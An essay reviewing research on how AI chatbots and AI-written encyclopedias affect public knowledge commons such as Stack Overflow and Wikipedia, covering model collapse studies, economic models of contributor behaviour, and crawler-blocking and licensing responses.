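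## Can AI supply the public good itself?

If a chatbot answers questions better than a forum did, readers may be better off even after the forum loses most of its contributors. Someone with a broken spreadsheet probably doesn't mind whether a volunteer or a machine explains how to fix it.

AI can also add to what everyone can use. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, the first correct one, ran to 129 pages and, like most proofs, left out steps that an expert can fill in. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is there. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community project to put the proof into Lean, which looked likely to take years. Dozens of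 AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. According to the company's technical report, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

Whether AI output like this can replace what contributors supplied depends partly on whether anyone publishes it, whether it adds to the archive, and whether other people can correct it. The proof does well on all three. Anyone can download its 13 million lines of code. The theorem was already known, so the new part is the checking. But the proof also includes 29,500 smaller theorems, and Buzzard thinks work like this is now robust enough for others to build on. Outsiders have already helped correct Lean, the software that checks the proof. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), described a fault that made Lean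 accept a bogus proof of the same theorem, and Lean's developers patched it. The fault doesn't make Anthropic's proof wrong.

The proof is open, but it was written by an internal Anthropic research model, which produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) in the process. Outsiders can do smaller projects, though. Anthropic's researchers put another well-known theorem into Lean in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

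### Why a subsidised service can look like a public good

Most AI output stays in a private chat, but AI companies can train later models on it. Nick Vincent and David Pham argue in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* that one person's work with a coding agent therefore still benefits many others, partly because companies offer free tiers and sell some services at a loss.

Vincent and Pham call these services "subsidized club goods". The company can shrink the subsidy, end it or spend it on someone else. For example, it might drop a $200-a-month plan and sell only $100,000 packages to managers who want to replace their staff. Chatbot users have no copy of the data to fall back on if that happens. Stack Exchange was also a private company's project, but it released its data publicly, so people with a copy could carry on without the company.

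Vincent and Pham accept that people are probably better off now than when they relied on Stack Overflow. They also think the total effort going into knowledge work may be rising, since almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces useful data, while most Stack Overflow visitors only read. But they worry about who controls the result. Competition between AI companies makes a sudden price rise less likely but doesn't make anyone's records public.

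Models that anyone can download remove part of this risk. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't take back the copies. The weights are then a public good, but running them takes hardware. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) needed 16 data-centre chips to run DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Most people would have to pay a company to run it, though any company could offer the service, and competition should hold the price down.

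An open model is also a fixed archive. It contains nothing about events after its training, and the next version appears only if the developer decides to release it. Users' conversations with it stay as private as those with any other model.

### How good are AI-written encyclopedias?

AI-written encyclopedias are at least public. The best-known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles.

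Much of Grokipedia restates Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia articles with a Creative Commons licence were on average 90 percent similar to Wikipedia's. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles from the two sites and found many close matches, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

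Readers have little power to correct Grokipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that they can suggest changes but can't make them. According to PolitiFact, they also can't see an article's past edits, and it is unclear whether a person or Grok fixes mistakes.

Saeed and Razniewski compared the accuracy of Grokipedia and LLMpedia on 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia they generated with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, which wrote the articles without looking anything up. Another AI model split the articles into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

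| Claims that Wikipedia… | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| supports | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| contradicts | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| neither supports nor contradicts | 13.3% | 19.1% |

This test treats Wikipedia as correct, so it can't show whether either encyclopedia improves on it. It also covers an early version of Grokipedia, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the later version is much less wordy. More recent models with web search should also do better than GPT-5-mini did from memory.

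Less famous subjects are a harder test. Saeed and Razniewski started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, had the model write an article for each subject that article linked to, and repeated the process with the new articles. Wikipedia supported 94 percent of the claims in articles one link away from Bush, but only 56 percent in articles six links away. The share it contradicted stayed at 2 percent or less, while the share that couldn't be checked against it rose from 4 to 43 percent. Many of those claims may be true, but AI could add the most on obscure subjects, where readers are least able to check what it writes.

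### What happens when volunteers control the AI?

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5 percent as many active contributors, according to one of its editors. In 2025 the community built WikiVault, a tool that uses AI mainly to translate articles from English. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but their assisted edits accounted for 11.1 percent of new articles and 27.0 percent of added text. The average assisted edit added almost 60 times as much text as the average other edit, though many of those other edits are small fixes.

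A translation repeats what is already in the archive, but it gives a Korean reader who can't read English something new. WikiVault's edits carry a visible tag, and any editor can correct them. The tool created more reviewing work, and when translations began arriving faster than volunteers could check them, the community limited its use. The translations also brought over English Wikipedia's judgements about what to include. The tool was little help with subjects distinctive to Korea, so editors put more of their own effort into those.

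AI has also done well on the much smaller task of writing short descriptions of Wikipedia articles. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes a trial in which 375 editors saw AI-written descriptions for 3,968 articles and could choose whether to use them. Other editors later undid only 20 of the AI-written descriptions.

### What happens when models learn from other models?

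Some generated text ends up in the training data of later models, which can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. Rare information disappears first, because a model's output is only a sample of what it learned. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model writes a new text of the same length, using each word about as often as it appeared in the original. The rare word has a 37 percent chance of being left out, in which case a model trained only on the new text won't learn it. A word that appeared ten times has less than one chance in 20,000 of being left out.

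In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran this process for 12 rounds with simple language models, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model trained on a mixture of the previous model's output and fresh passages from the book. Le then counted how many of the book's rarer words (those outside its 1,000 most common) were still in the training text.

| Training text in each round | Rare words left after 12 rounds |
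|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh text | 49% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% |
| All text from every earlier round, kept | 100% |

The main reason to doubt the worst predictions of model collapse is that developers normally keep their old data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many prominent studies assume developers delete their data after every round of training. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers could look at the same chart and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. But Schaeffer and colleagues agree that losing rare information is a real threat.

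Nobody has established a single safe share of AI-generated training data. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models stayed within 3 percent of their normal performance with up to 20 percent generated data, and got 8 to 15 percent worse beyond 30 percent. About a quarter of web pages now contain some AI text, so an unfiltered copy of the web would fall between those levels. But filtering and the type of text also matter. Mixing in AI rewordings of human text improved models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), while AI-written textbook material often made them worse.

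Theoretical results are more discouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1 percent of its training data is AI-generated. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derived a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability, and it is higher than earlier work implied. With only 100 possible outputs and the usual sampling setting, it would require more than 20,000 human examples for each generated one. Much less human data may be enough, though, because meeting this ratio is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

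Old data can't show what has changed since it was collected. To measure the effect on models, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a series of models on 30 percent fresh text, with each model building on the one before. When nobody moved, the models named the right city for 65 percent of people. When 40 percent of people moved between rounds, the models named the right city for only 28 percent and a former city for another 21 percent. Models trained only on current text were right a little over half the time in both cases. The archive therefore protects models against forgetting, but they need a flow of new reports to stay up to date.

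### When would everyone be better off without AI?

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models what happens if AI gets worse as more people use it. In the model, people work in pairs on something that benefits both, and each can do their own share, leave it to AI or do nothing.

Suppose people work in pairs, and each person's share of the work is worth 2.25 to each partner and takes 2 in effort. When everyone does their share, each person gains 0.25 from their own work and 2.25 from their partner's, for a total of 2.5. Then AI arrives. Using it takes only 1.5 in effort, and its work is as good as a person's at first, but the quality falls as more people use it and later models train on the results. People switch until half of them use AI, whose work is then worth only 1.75 to each partner. Using AI now gains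 a person 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25, the same as doing the work themselves, so nobody has a reason to switch back. But the average partner's work is now worth 2 instead of 2.25, so everyone's total has dropped to 2.25.

The outcome depends on whether people would do the task without AI and how severe the collapse is. The table shows the average total per person before and after AI, using Baumann and colleagues' illustrative values.

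| | Mild collapse | Severe collapse |
|---|---|---|
| People would do the task without AI | 2.5 → 2.6 | 2.5 → 2.25 |
| Nobody would do the task without AI | 0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.375 |

When nobody would otherwise do the task, AI helps even if collapse is severe. WikiVault's translations are probably close to this case, since few volunteers had time to write them by hand. When people would do the task anyway and collapse is severe enough that some of them still do, AI always lowers the total. Baumann and colleagues put poetry, journalism and scientific research in this group. With mild collapse, AI helps only if the effort it saves is worth more than the quality it loses. People who get used to AI for dull tasks could also start using it for tasks where it does harm.

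The model assumes that AI's work is never better than a person's and that AI gets worse the more it is used. So far, AI models have improved as their use has grown, and developers can limit model collapse by keeping old data and filtering new data. Baumann and colleagues write that AI adoption will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce welfare unless somebody intervenes, but a result that depends on those assumptions can't support such a strong claim.

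### One global model or many local ones?

Even if AI models don't collapse, one model for everybody could spread knowledge less well than many specialised sources. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a theoretical model in which people start with some first-hand information and adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system learns from these beliefs and passes its summary back to everyone.

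A fishing town knows its harbour, and a mountain village knows its pass. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that giving each place a local newspaper or specialised AI system that learns from the people who know the subject always beats having neither source. A single global system gives a community's input the same weight on every subject, so if it learns mostly from the fishing town, it answers well about the harbour but poorly about the pass. Replacing the two local sources with the global one therefore makes learning worse on at least one subject.

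Updating the global system too quickly also does harm, because it soon learns from beliefs it has just shaped. Beyond a certain speed, almost no choice of weights reliably gives better results than having no AI.

The result depends on the global system using the same weights for every subject. A chatbot that searches the web can use the harbour office's page for one question and a climbing club's page for the other, so it can behave more like the local sources. But somebody still has to write those pages, and the model doesn't cover that because everyone gets their first-hand information at the start and nothing new arrives.

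### What still needs a person to report it?

Le's paper includes a simple model of who supplies new information. People can find out a fact for themselves, which takes effort equal to 30 percent of the fact's value to them, or ask an AI with almost no effort. Asking is the better choice as long as the AI is right more than 70 percent of the time. As more people ask, fewer write down facts they found themselves, and the AI gets worse until it is right exactly 70 percent of the time. People are then no better off than before the AI existed, unless finding facts takes some of them more effort than others. If 5 percent of facts change with each new AI model, about 12 percent of the training text still has to come from people who found out facts for themselves.

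People benefit much more from an AI's answers when they can check them easily. If checking an answer takes effort worth 5 percent of the fact's value, and people look into the question themselves when the answer is wrong, the average benefit rises from 70 to 93 percent of the fact's value. Sensors and agents could also help by supplying new information without anyone having to choose between asking an AI and investigating for themselves.

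How much they can supply depends on the kind of knowledge:

- **Recent knowledge** is often within an agent's reach if it concerns software. An agent can install an update, run into the fault and test a fix. It can't find out why the developers made the change unless one of them explains it.
- **Local knowledge** is partly measurable. Sensors can report river levels, traffic and air quality, and an agent can check whether a shop has changed its opening hours online. Neither will notice that residents have stopped using a footpath because of a dog.
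- **First-hand knowledge** has to come from the person who has it. A patient knows how a treatment felt, and a tenant knows what the landlord said at the door. An AI can interview them and write up the answers, but it can't replace them.

Even when an agent finds something new, somebody has to publish it. A coding agent that finds an undocumented fix could post it publicly with a short test that lets a volunteer check it in a minute or two.

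## Do economic models predict collapse or adjustment?

In Chan's model, lost visits can deplete the supply of content. In the model of Baumann and colleagues, AI can get worse as more people rely on it. Neither models a volunteer's decision whether to answer a stranger's question. Other economic models do, and their predictions range from a small improvement to the complete loss of shared knowledge. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, several of which researchers could check against data.

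### Contributors may take on harder questions

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, thinks it probably won't. His model describes a site like Stack Overflow. A user posts a question, and one randomly chosen contributor sees it. If she chooses not to answer, another contributor sees it in the next period, and so on until somebody answers.

Answering costs her C, which is the same for everyone, plus a personal cost that varies between contributors. An answer is worth V to users. She counts a fraction α of that as her own benefit, whoever writes the answer, and gets an extra reward u, such as reputation, if she writes it herself. Waiting is tempting because somebody else may do the work, but a benefit that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much to her. She therefore answers if her personal cost is no higher than a threshold t, where answering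 and waiting are equally good:

αV + u − (C + t) = αV × δp ÷ (1 − δ(1 − p))

The left side is her payoff from answering, the right side is her payoff from waiting, and p is the chance that the next contributor will answer. Without AI, p is the share of contributors whose personal cost is below t.

Now suppose AI instantly answers every question that would cost a person less than k to answer, and users post only the rest. The next contributor will answer only if her cost is between k and t, so p is smaller. Waiting is therefore worth less, and t rises.

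For example, let personal costs range evenly from 0 to 1, with αV = 0.8, u = C and δ = 0.9. Without AI, p equals t and the equation simplifies to 0.9t² + 0.1t = 0.08, so t is about 0.248. If AI handles everything below 0.15, p equals t − 0.15 and the equation becomes 0.9p² + 0.235p = 0.065, so p is about 0.168 and t about 0.318. Without AI, someone with a cost of 0.30 leaves the question, because waiting is worth 0.55 to her and answering is worth 0.50. With AI, waiting is worth 0.48, so she answers.

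| AI answers costs below | People answer costs of | Width of the human band | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | None | 0 | 0.80 |

Gans concludes that the pool of training data, including AI's answers, grows because people and AI together now answer questions with costs up to 0.32 instead of 0.25. A public archive that never receives AI's answers gets only those from people, which span a cost range about a third narrower than before, with some hard answers added and all the easy ones lost.

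How bad that is depends on what hard answers are worth. In the model every answer is worth the same V, so the archive gets about a third less value. If an answer's value instead rose in proportion to its cost, the archive would get 28 percent more. But even then, it would get 14 percent less once AI handled questions with costs up to 0.50. The adjustment therefore helps a public archive only while AI is limited to fairly easy questions.

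Posted questions also wait longer, with about six contributors on average seeing a question before one of them answers, up from four. In the model, a question can wait indefinitely, so somebody eventually answers it, whereas on a real site it moves down the list until people stop seeing it.

If AI could answer everything, it wouldn't matter in Gans's model that the archive received nothing, because AI's ability stays at k whatever happens to the archive. Nothing in the model goes out of date, so AI never needs an answer that nobody has written. In Le's simulation, people kept moving between cities, and AI models trained mostly on old text gave the wrong city most of the time.

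Gans also names conditions under which his result fails. A site funded by advertising may lose so much revenue that it closes. The reward u may also shrink, either because fewer users are around to award reputation points or because contributors dislike giving AI companies free material. In the example above, a fall in u of only about 0.18, less than a quarter of αV, would cancel the whole rise in the threshold. The fall in uploads on Unsplash suggests that such a reaction is realistic. An AI company could pay for answers, but payment has less effect than it seems, because it also makes others more likely to answer, which gives each contributor more reason to wait.

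The evidence from Stack Overflow supports half of the prediction. Questions got harder after ChatGPT's release. Han and colleagues found the same shift across 30 programming languages, and it was larger in languages that already had many questions on the site, as expected if AI takes over what it has seen most often. But the people who mostly wrote answers became less active rather than more, possibly because they had fewer questions to answer or had become less willing.

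### Contributors may leave instead

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) builds on Gans's idea but lets contributors leave. In each period, everyone gets a problem that is either routine or new. A person first tries to solve hers alone, using a search engine or AI. If that fails, she posts it if the chance of an answer justifies the effort of writing the question. She also answers one question from somebody else if volunteering is worth more to her than continuing her own work. AI makes her own work more productive, so she gives up more by volunteering.

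When questions outnumber contributors, the result is:

share of questions answered = (contributors ÷ questions) × share of contributors willing to answer the question they see

AI changes all three numbers. It takes questions away, which shortens the queue. It takes mostly routine ones, so the rest are more worth answering and contributors become more willing, as in Gans's model. It also draws contributors back to their own work. Some invented numbers show how these effects combine:

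| Situation | Questions | Contributors | Willing to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 400 | 50% | 200 (20%) |
| AI takes half the questions | 500 | 400 | 50% | 200 (40%) |
| Contributors also become more willing | 500 | 400 | 60% | 240 (48%) |
| Three quarters of contributors also leave | 500 | 100 | 60% | 60 (12%) |

This site can lose half its questions and still produce as many answers, because it had too few contributors to begin with. But losing contributors harms it.

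Sun derives a test from this. If AI only reduced the number of questions, the share answered should rise. If both fall, contributors must have left in large numbers too.

The two declines also reinforce each other. People who expect no answer stop posting questions, and once questions become scarce, some contributors find nothing to answer and leave. A slower feedback loop runs through the archive. A richer archive improves AI tools, which makes people's own work more rewarding and draws more contributors away. But if the archive is too thin, contributors have little to build on and answering takes too much effort, so a site needs a minimum archive to survive.

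In Sun's worked example, the archive loses 15 percent of its value each period. It settles at 2.64 units without AI and at 1.55 with it, about 41 percent smaller. If it falls below roughly 0.15 units, it shrinks towards nothing, with or without AI. So even with AI, a healthy archive in this example settles at about ten times that minimum. If somebody published more than about half of the new problems that people solve privately with AI, the archive would recover from any size. Publishing these wouldn't help with questions that go unanswered because contributors have left.

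### Has the share of answered questions fallen?

The number of questions on Stack Overflow has collapsed, but Sun leaves open whether the share that gets resolved has fallen too. Answers per question may also have fallen, according to estimates by del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors, but that doesn't necessarily mean more questions go unanswered, since a question that used to get three answers may now get two.

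Better figures exist for a smaller site in the same network, where programmers ask about the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) analysed all 54,637 questions posted there from 2016 to 2025.

| Year | Questions | Never answered | Median wait for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 12% | 2.3 hours |
| 2018 | 10,392 | 14% | 1.4 hours |
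| 2021 | 7,488 | 25% | 4.5 hours |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 18% | 3.4 hours |
| 2025 | 873 | 31% | 12.8 hours |

Between 2022 and 2025, questions fell by 90 percent and a larger share of them went unanswered, a pattern that Sun's test attributes to departing contributors. The number of questions with an answer dropped from 6,811 to 602. Sun's formula for splitting such a decline, applied here to all questions, attributes about 90 percent of it to fewer questions and 10 percent to a lower chance of an answer. But losing contributors may also have discouraged some people from posting, so their departure could account for more than 10 percent of the decline.

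This is weak evidence about AI. The share of unanswered questions had already doubled by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and interest in Ethereum rises and falls with cryptocurrency booms. The people asking had also changed. Abdelaziz found that questions from users with very low reputation were much less likely to get an accepted answer. A shift towards such users could account for up to 59 percent of the fall in the share of questions with an accepted answer.

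In Sun's model, the effort of answering depends on how well a question suits the contributor, and the test also relies on the model's questionable assumption that new problems are no harder to answer than routine ones. If new problems are harder and AI leaves mostly those, the share of questions answered can fall even if no contributors leave. Abdelaziz found that changes in topic explained almost none of the fall in accepted answers, but this doesn't rule out a shift toward harder questions, because one topic can include both trivial and very hard ones. A count of the people who still write answers would be better evidence of departures than the share of questions answered.

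### People may stop learning for themselves

The most alarming model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), is about learning in general. It assumes that every task requires both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the case. A doctor, for example, has to understand both medicine and the patient in front of her. In the model, understanding the patient is useless if she knows no medicine.

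A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient, which is why she makes the effort, and also a little about medicine, which reaches other doctors through conversations, journals and websites. Her own contribution to medicine is too small to affect her future decisions, so she ignores it when deciding how much to study. The same free-riding makes a programmer stop working on a public guide too early. When AI gives the doctor good advice about the patient, she studies less, and these small contributions to medicine dwindle.

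General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision X, which is higher when people are less uncertain. From one period to the next it follows this equation:

1/Xₙₑₓₜ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort reveals, and Σ² is how much the world changes in a period. If Σ² is 0.1 and X is 4, the community must add about 2.67 units of precision each period to keep X at 4. If effort falls and adds only one unit each period, X eventually falls to 2.7.

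Effort drops further as X falls, because learning about a case benefits only people with enough general knowledge to use it. The long-run result therefore depends on how strongly effort responds to its benefit, which economists call its elasticity.

- **If the elasticity is below 4,** general knowledge always settles at one positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but any small stock of knowledge recovers to it.
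- **If the elasticity is above 4,** there can be two stable outcomes, a high level and zero. A tipping point lies between them. A community above it moves towards the high level, and a community below it loses everything.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. At that level, a 10 percent drop in the payoff cuts effort by 34 percent, and halving the payoff cuts it by 94 percent.

In the case with two outcomes, more accurate AI lowers the high level of knowledge and raises the tipping point. At a certain accuracy the two meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge falls to zero in every community, however much the community knew at the start. The collapse is sudden because the high level is still well above zero just before it disappears. The AI still gives accurate advice about each case, but nobody knows enough to use it.

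### How accurate should AI be?

More accurate AI advice improves today's decisions, but by less and less as the advice approaches perfection. It also reduces general knowledge over time, and each further loss does more harm as that knowledge gets scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, people are best off with AI that is less accurate than it could be, even when the elasticity is below 4 and collapse isn't a threat.

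When collapse is possible, the best accuracy may be close to the accuracy that causes it. In very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the collapse level approaches 1/α, where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the ratio is above 80 percent. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by 25 percent would cause the collapse.

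Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless derive a policy from the model. A regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt general knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy by adding random errors. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes both steps as necessary, but in the paper itself the suspension is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is still high enough.

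Pooling has no such drawback. When more people share what they learn, general knowledge rises, people find learning more worthwhile and the tipping point falls. Forums, free software repositories and Wikipedia are ways of pooling, so this part of the model applies to the open internet. But the protection grows slowly with size. In large communities, the accuracy of AI that a community can withstand rises with the logarithm of its size, so growing from a thousand members to a million only about doubles it.

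AI can also improve pooling, for example by finding and summarising what people have written. In an extension of the model, this prevents the decline only if pooling improves very quickly as AI becomes more accurate. Private chats could weaken pooling, because people who work problems out with a chatbot can learn without sharing. The danger to websites could therefore be greater than in the basic model, where AI reduces effort but doesn't affect pooling.

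Another extension lets AI produce general knowledge by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind fields where a computer can check the result, such as games and formal proofs. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a recent example. With a steady supply of this synthetic data, knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice still reduces the amount of knowledge because people learn less. The supply is likely to be much smaller in open-ended fields, where nothing checks the output automatically.

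### What do the critics dispute?

The collapse depends on an elasticity above 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured it and expect it to vary a great deal. Doctors, lawyers and engineers won't abandon their training even if a machine gives good answers, because they face licensing rules and liability for mistakes. The MIT Stone Center makes a similar exception for professions with compulsory training, where AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

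This is a good reason to doubt a collapse of medicine, but it is less reassuring about volunteers, who need no licence to answer questions on a forum and face no liability for staying silent. Sharing may also drop faster than learning, a case Acemoglu and colleagues cover in another extension. If public contributions fall twice as fast as effort in percentage terms, collapse becomes possible at an elasticity of 2 instead of 4. Effort would still have to respond strongly, falling by at least 75 percent when the payoff halves.

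Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and makes an effort only to do better at the task. In reality, some people learn out of curiosity and would continue even if AI removed the practical benefit. Curiosity would keep effort from vanishing, but it gives people no particular reason to publish what they learn. The pleasure of explaining things to others probably matters more for the open web.

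The model also leaves out older people. Some evolutionary anthropologists explain long human lives by the help that grandmothers give younger relatives, and Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* argues that teachers and senior practitioners similarly help preserve knowledge. They don't do this to solve their own cases, so good AI advice on cases doesn't discourage them. Robbins notes that adding even a few such people to the model has the same mathematical effect as adding synthetic data, because general knowledge can no longer stay at zero.

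Robbins is right about the zero, but in the synthetic-data extension more accurate AI still reduces knowledge. Today's experienced teachers learned by struggling with cases as novices, and if novices stop doing that, the supply of teachers runs out a generation later. Experienced people can also be discouraged, as the departures of high-reputation users from Stack Overflow suggest.

The assumption that AI advice adds nothing to general knowledge is also becoming harder to defend. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. They add that AI can help people share what they learn by turning a hard case into a report or a quick fix into documentation. This raises λ in the equation. If AI doubled λ and halved effort, the flow of new general knowledge wouldn't change.

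Kallel and El Louadi also recall that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that similar alarms about later technologies proved wrong. They admit that AI may be different because it can replace the reasoning itself. Past false alarms are a reason to want evidence, but they can't show whether this one is false.

Unlike critics who find the model too gloomy, Fetzer thinks it understates the problem, because companies can sell predictions about individuals but earn little from checking and maintaining shared knowledge (*Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*). The model doesn't include companies, so it can't show whether they would make things worse.

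### What would the data have to show?

Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams or companies that got AI tools at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and shared code, and distinguish people who contribute less from those who stop. This is hard because discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see.

A decline in the quality of AI advice has been described as the most distinctive prediction of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, on the reasoning that AI draws on the same general knowledge that people have stopped adding to. But in the model's equations, the accuracy of AI advice is fixed, and people lose the ability to use it. The better test would be whether decisions get worse even though the advice is still good.

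| Model | Would support it | Would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans | Questions get harder, and each remaining contributor becomes more willing to answer them | Willingness falls although the questions are harder | Questions on Stack Overflow got harder, but regular answerers wrote less |
| Sun | Questions, active answerers and the share of questions answered all fall, mainly on sites where AI is good at the subject | The share answered holds steady or rises as questions fall | Questions and the share answered both fell on the Ethereum site, but the share was falling before ChatGPT |
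| Acemoglu and colleagues | Learning and sharing drop steeply as AI gets more accurate, least where training is compulsory, and decisions eventually get worse | People keep learning and sharing, or AI adds as much general knowledge as they stop adding | Public questions have collapsed on Stack Overflow, but nobody has measured the elasticity of learning |

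## Can contributors be supported without closing the web?

Sites can protect their work with paywalls and logins, but shutting people out turns a public good into a club good, and most of the people turned away are readers the site never hears from. Suppose 10,000 people a year read a guide that is worth $5 to 200 of them and 40 cents to each of the others. If the author charges $5, she earns $1,000, but the other 9,800 people lose $3,920 worth of help that she could have given them at almost no cost.

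A better remedy would support the author while leaving the guide open. It would also reach people who write one answer or correct one paragraph and have no company to negotiate for them.

### Can sites shut out machines and let people in?

A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away without affecting human readers, though crawlers can ignore the request. Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about three quarters of 30 large newspaper sites had at some point asked OpenAI's crawlers to stay away.

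Blocking AI crawlers seems to have reduced newspapers' traffic, at least at first. The newspapers blocked crawlers at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had blocked them with those that hadn't yet, or never did. Within six weeks, the blockers had about 7 percent fewer visits. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures. One tracks the browsing of American households, so the fall probably isn't just the loss of crawler visits, though the household estimate isn't statistically significant by itself. After about 20 weeks, the overall effect was no longer significant either. Among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, Zhao and Berman found no fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a loss of 9 percent.

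Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a newspaper less often after it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it. But a 7 percent drop in six weeks seems large for that explanation, because chatbots sent few visitors in 2023 and blocking doesn't erase what a model has already learned. Their main analysis also ends in May 2024, before AI Overviews. Chatbots search the web far more now, so a newspaper might lose more by blocking them today. A volunteer-run site that crawlers keep knocking offline still has a good reason to block them.

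Cloudflare began testing a compromise called pay per crawl in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, the site responds with a price that the crawler must pay to get access. People can still read the page for free.

Most sites would probably earn little by charging AI companies for each copy of a page. Suppose AI answers take 380 of a page's 1,000 monthly visits, which at $10 per thousand were worth $3.80. If five AI companies each copy the page once a month, each would have to pay 76 cents a copy to make up the loss, and a company that can find a similar page for free won't pay that. A price per copy also doesn't rise with use, even though one copy can serve a million answers. Chan's royalties for lost visitors would solve that problem, but only if AI companies reported how they used each page. On a forum, either kind of payment would go to the owner, and the person who wrote the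 answer would get nothing.

Controls on crawlers can also shut out archives and researchers. For this reason, Creative Commons calls restricting access the "most uncomfortable tactic", though it thinks such controls look increasingly necessary if AI companies won't cooperate voluntarily.

### Who gets a licensing deal?

Large publishers can sell permission to use their work, or sue. Brazil's *Folha* did both, settling its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Others have joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, and whose more than 40 new members include *The New York Times* and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). But a hobbyist with a good page about beekeeping can't afford a lawsuit, and withdrawing the page would make little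 difference to an AI company.

Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its text, so the Wikimedia Foundation sells delivery rather than permission. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, supplies articles in bulk, with fast updates and in a form software can easily process. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too. Although the service is a club good, the encyclopedia remains a public good, so readers lose nothing. The money helps pay for the servers and staff that every editor relies on. None of it goes to editors, which may be for the best, since payment can crowd out volunteers' existing motives.

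Fees don't bring readers back, though. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026) summarises a study by Open Future, a think tank, and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association. The two organisations argue that the cycle in which some readers become editors or donors is breaking. A company could pay for Wikipedia's text and still answer questions without mentioning Wikipedia.

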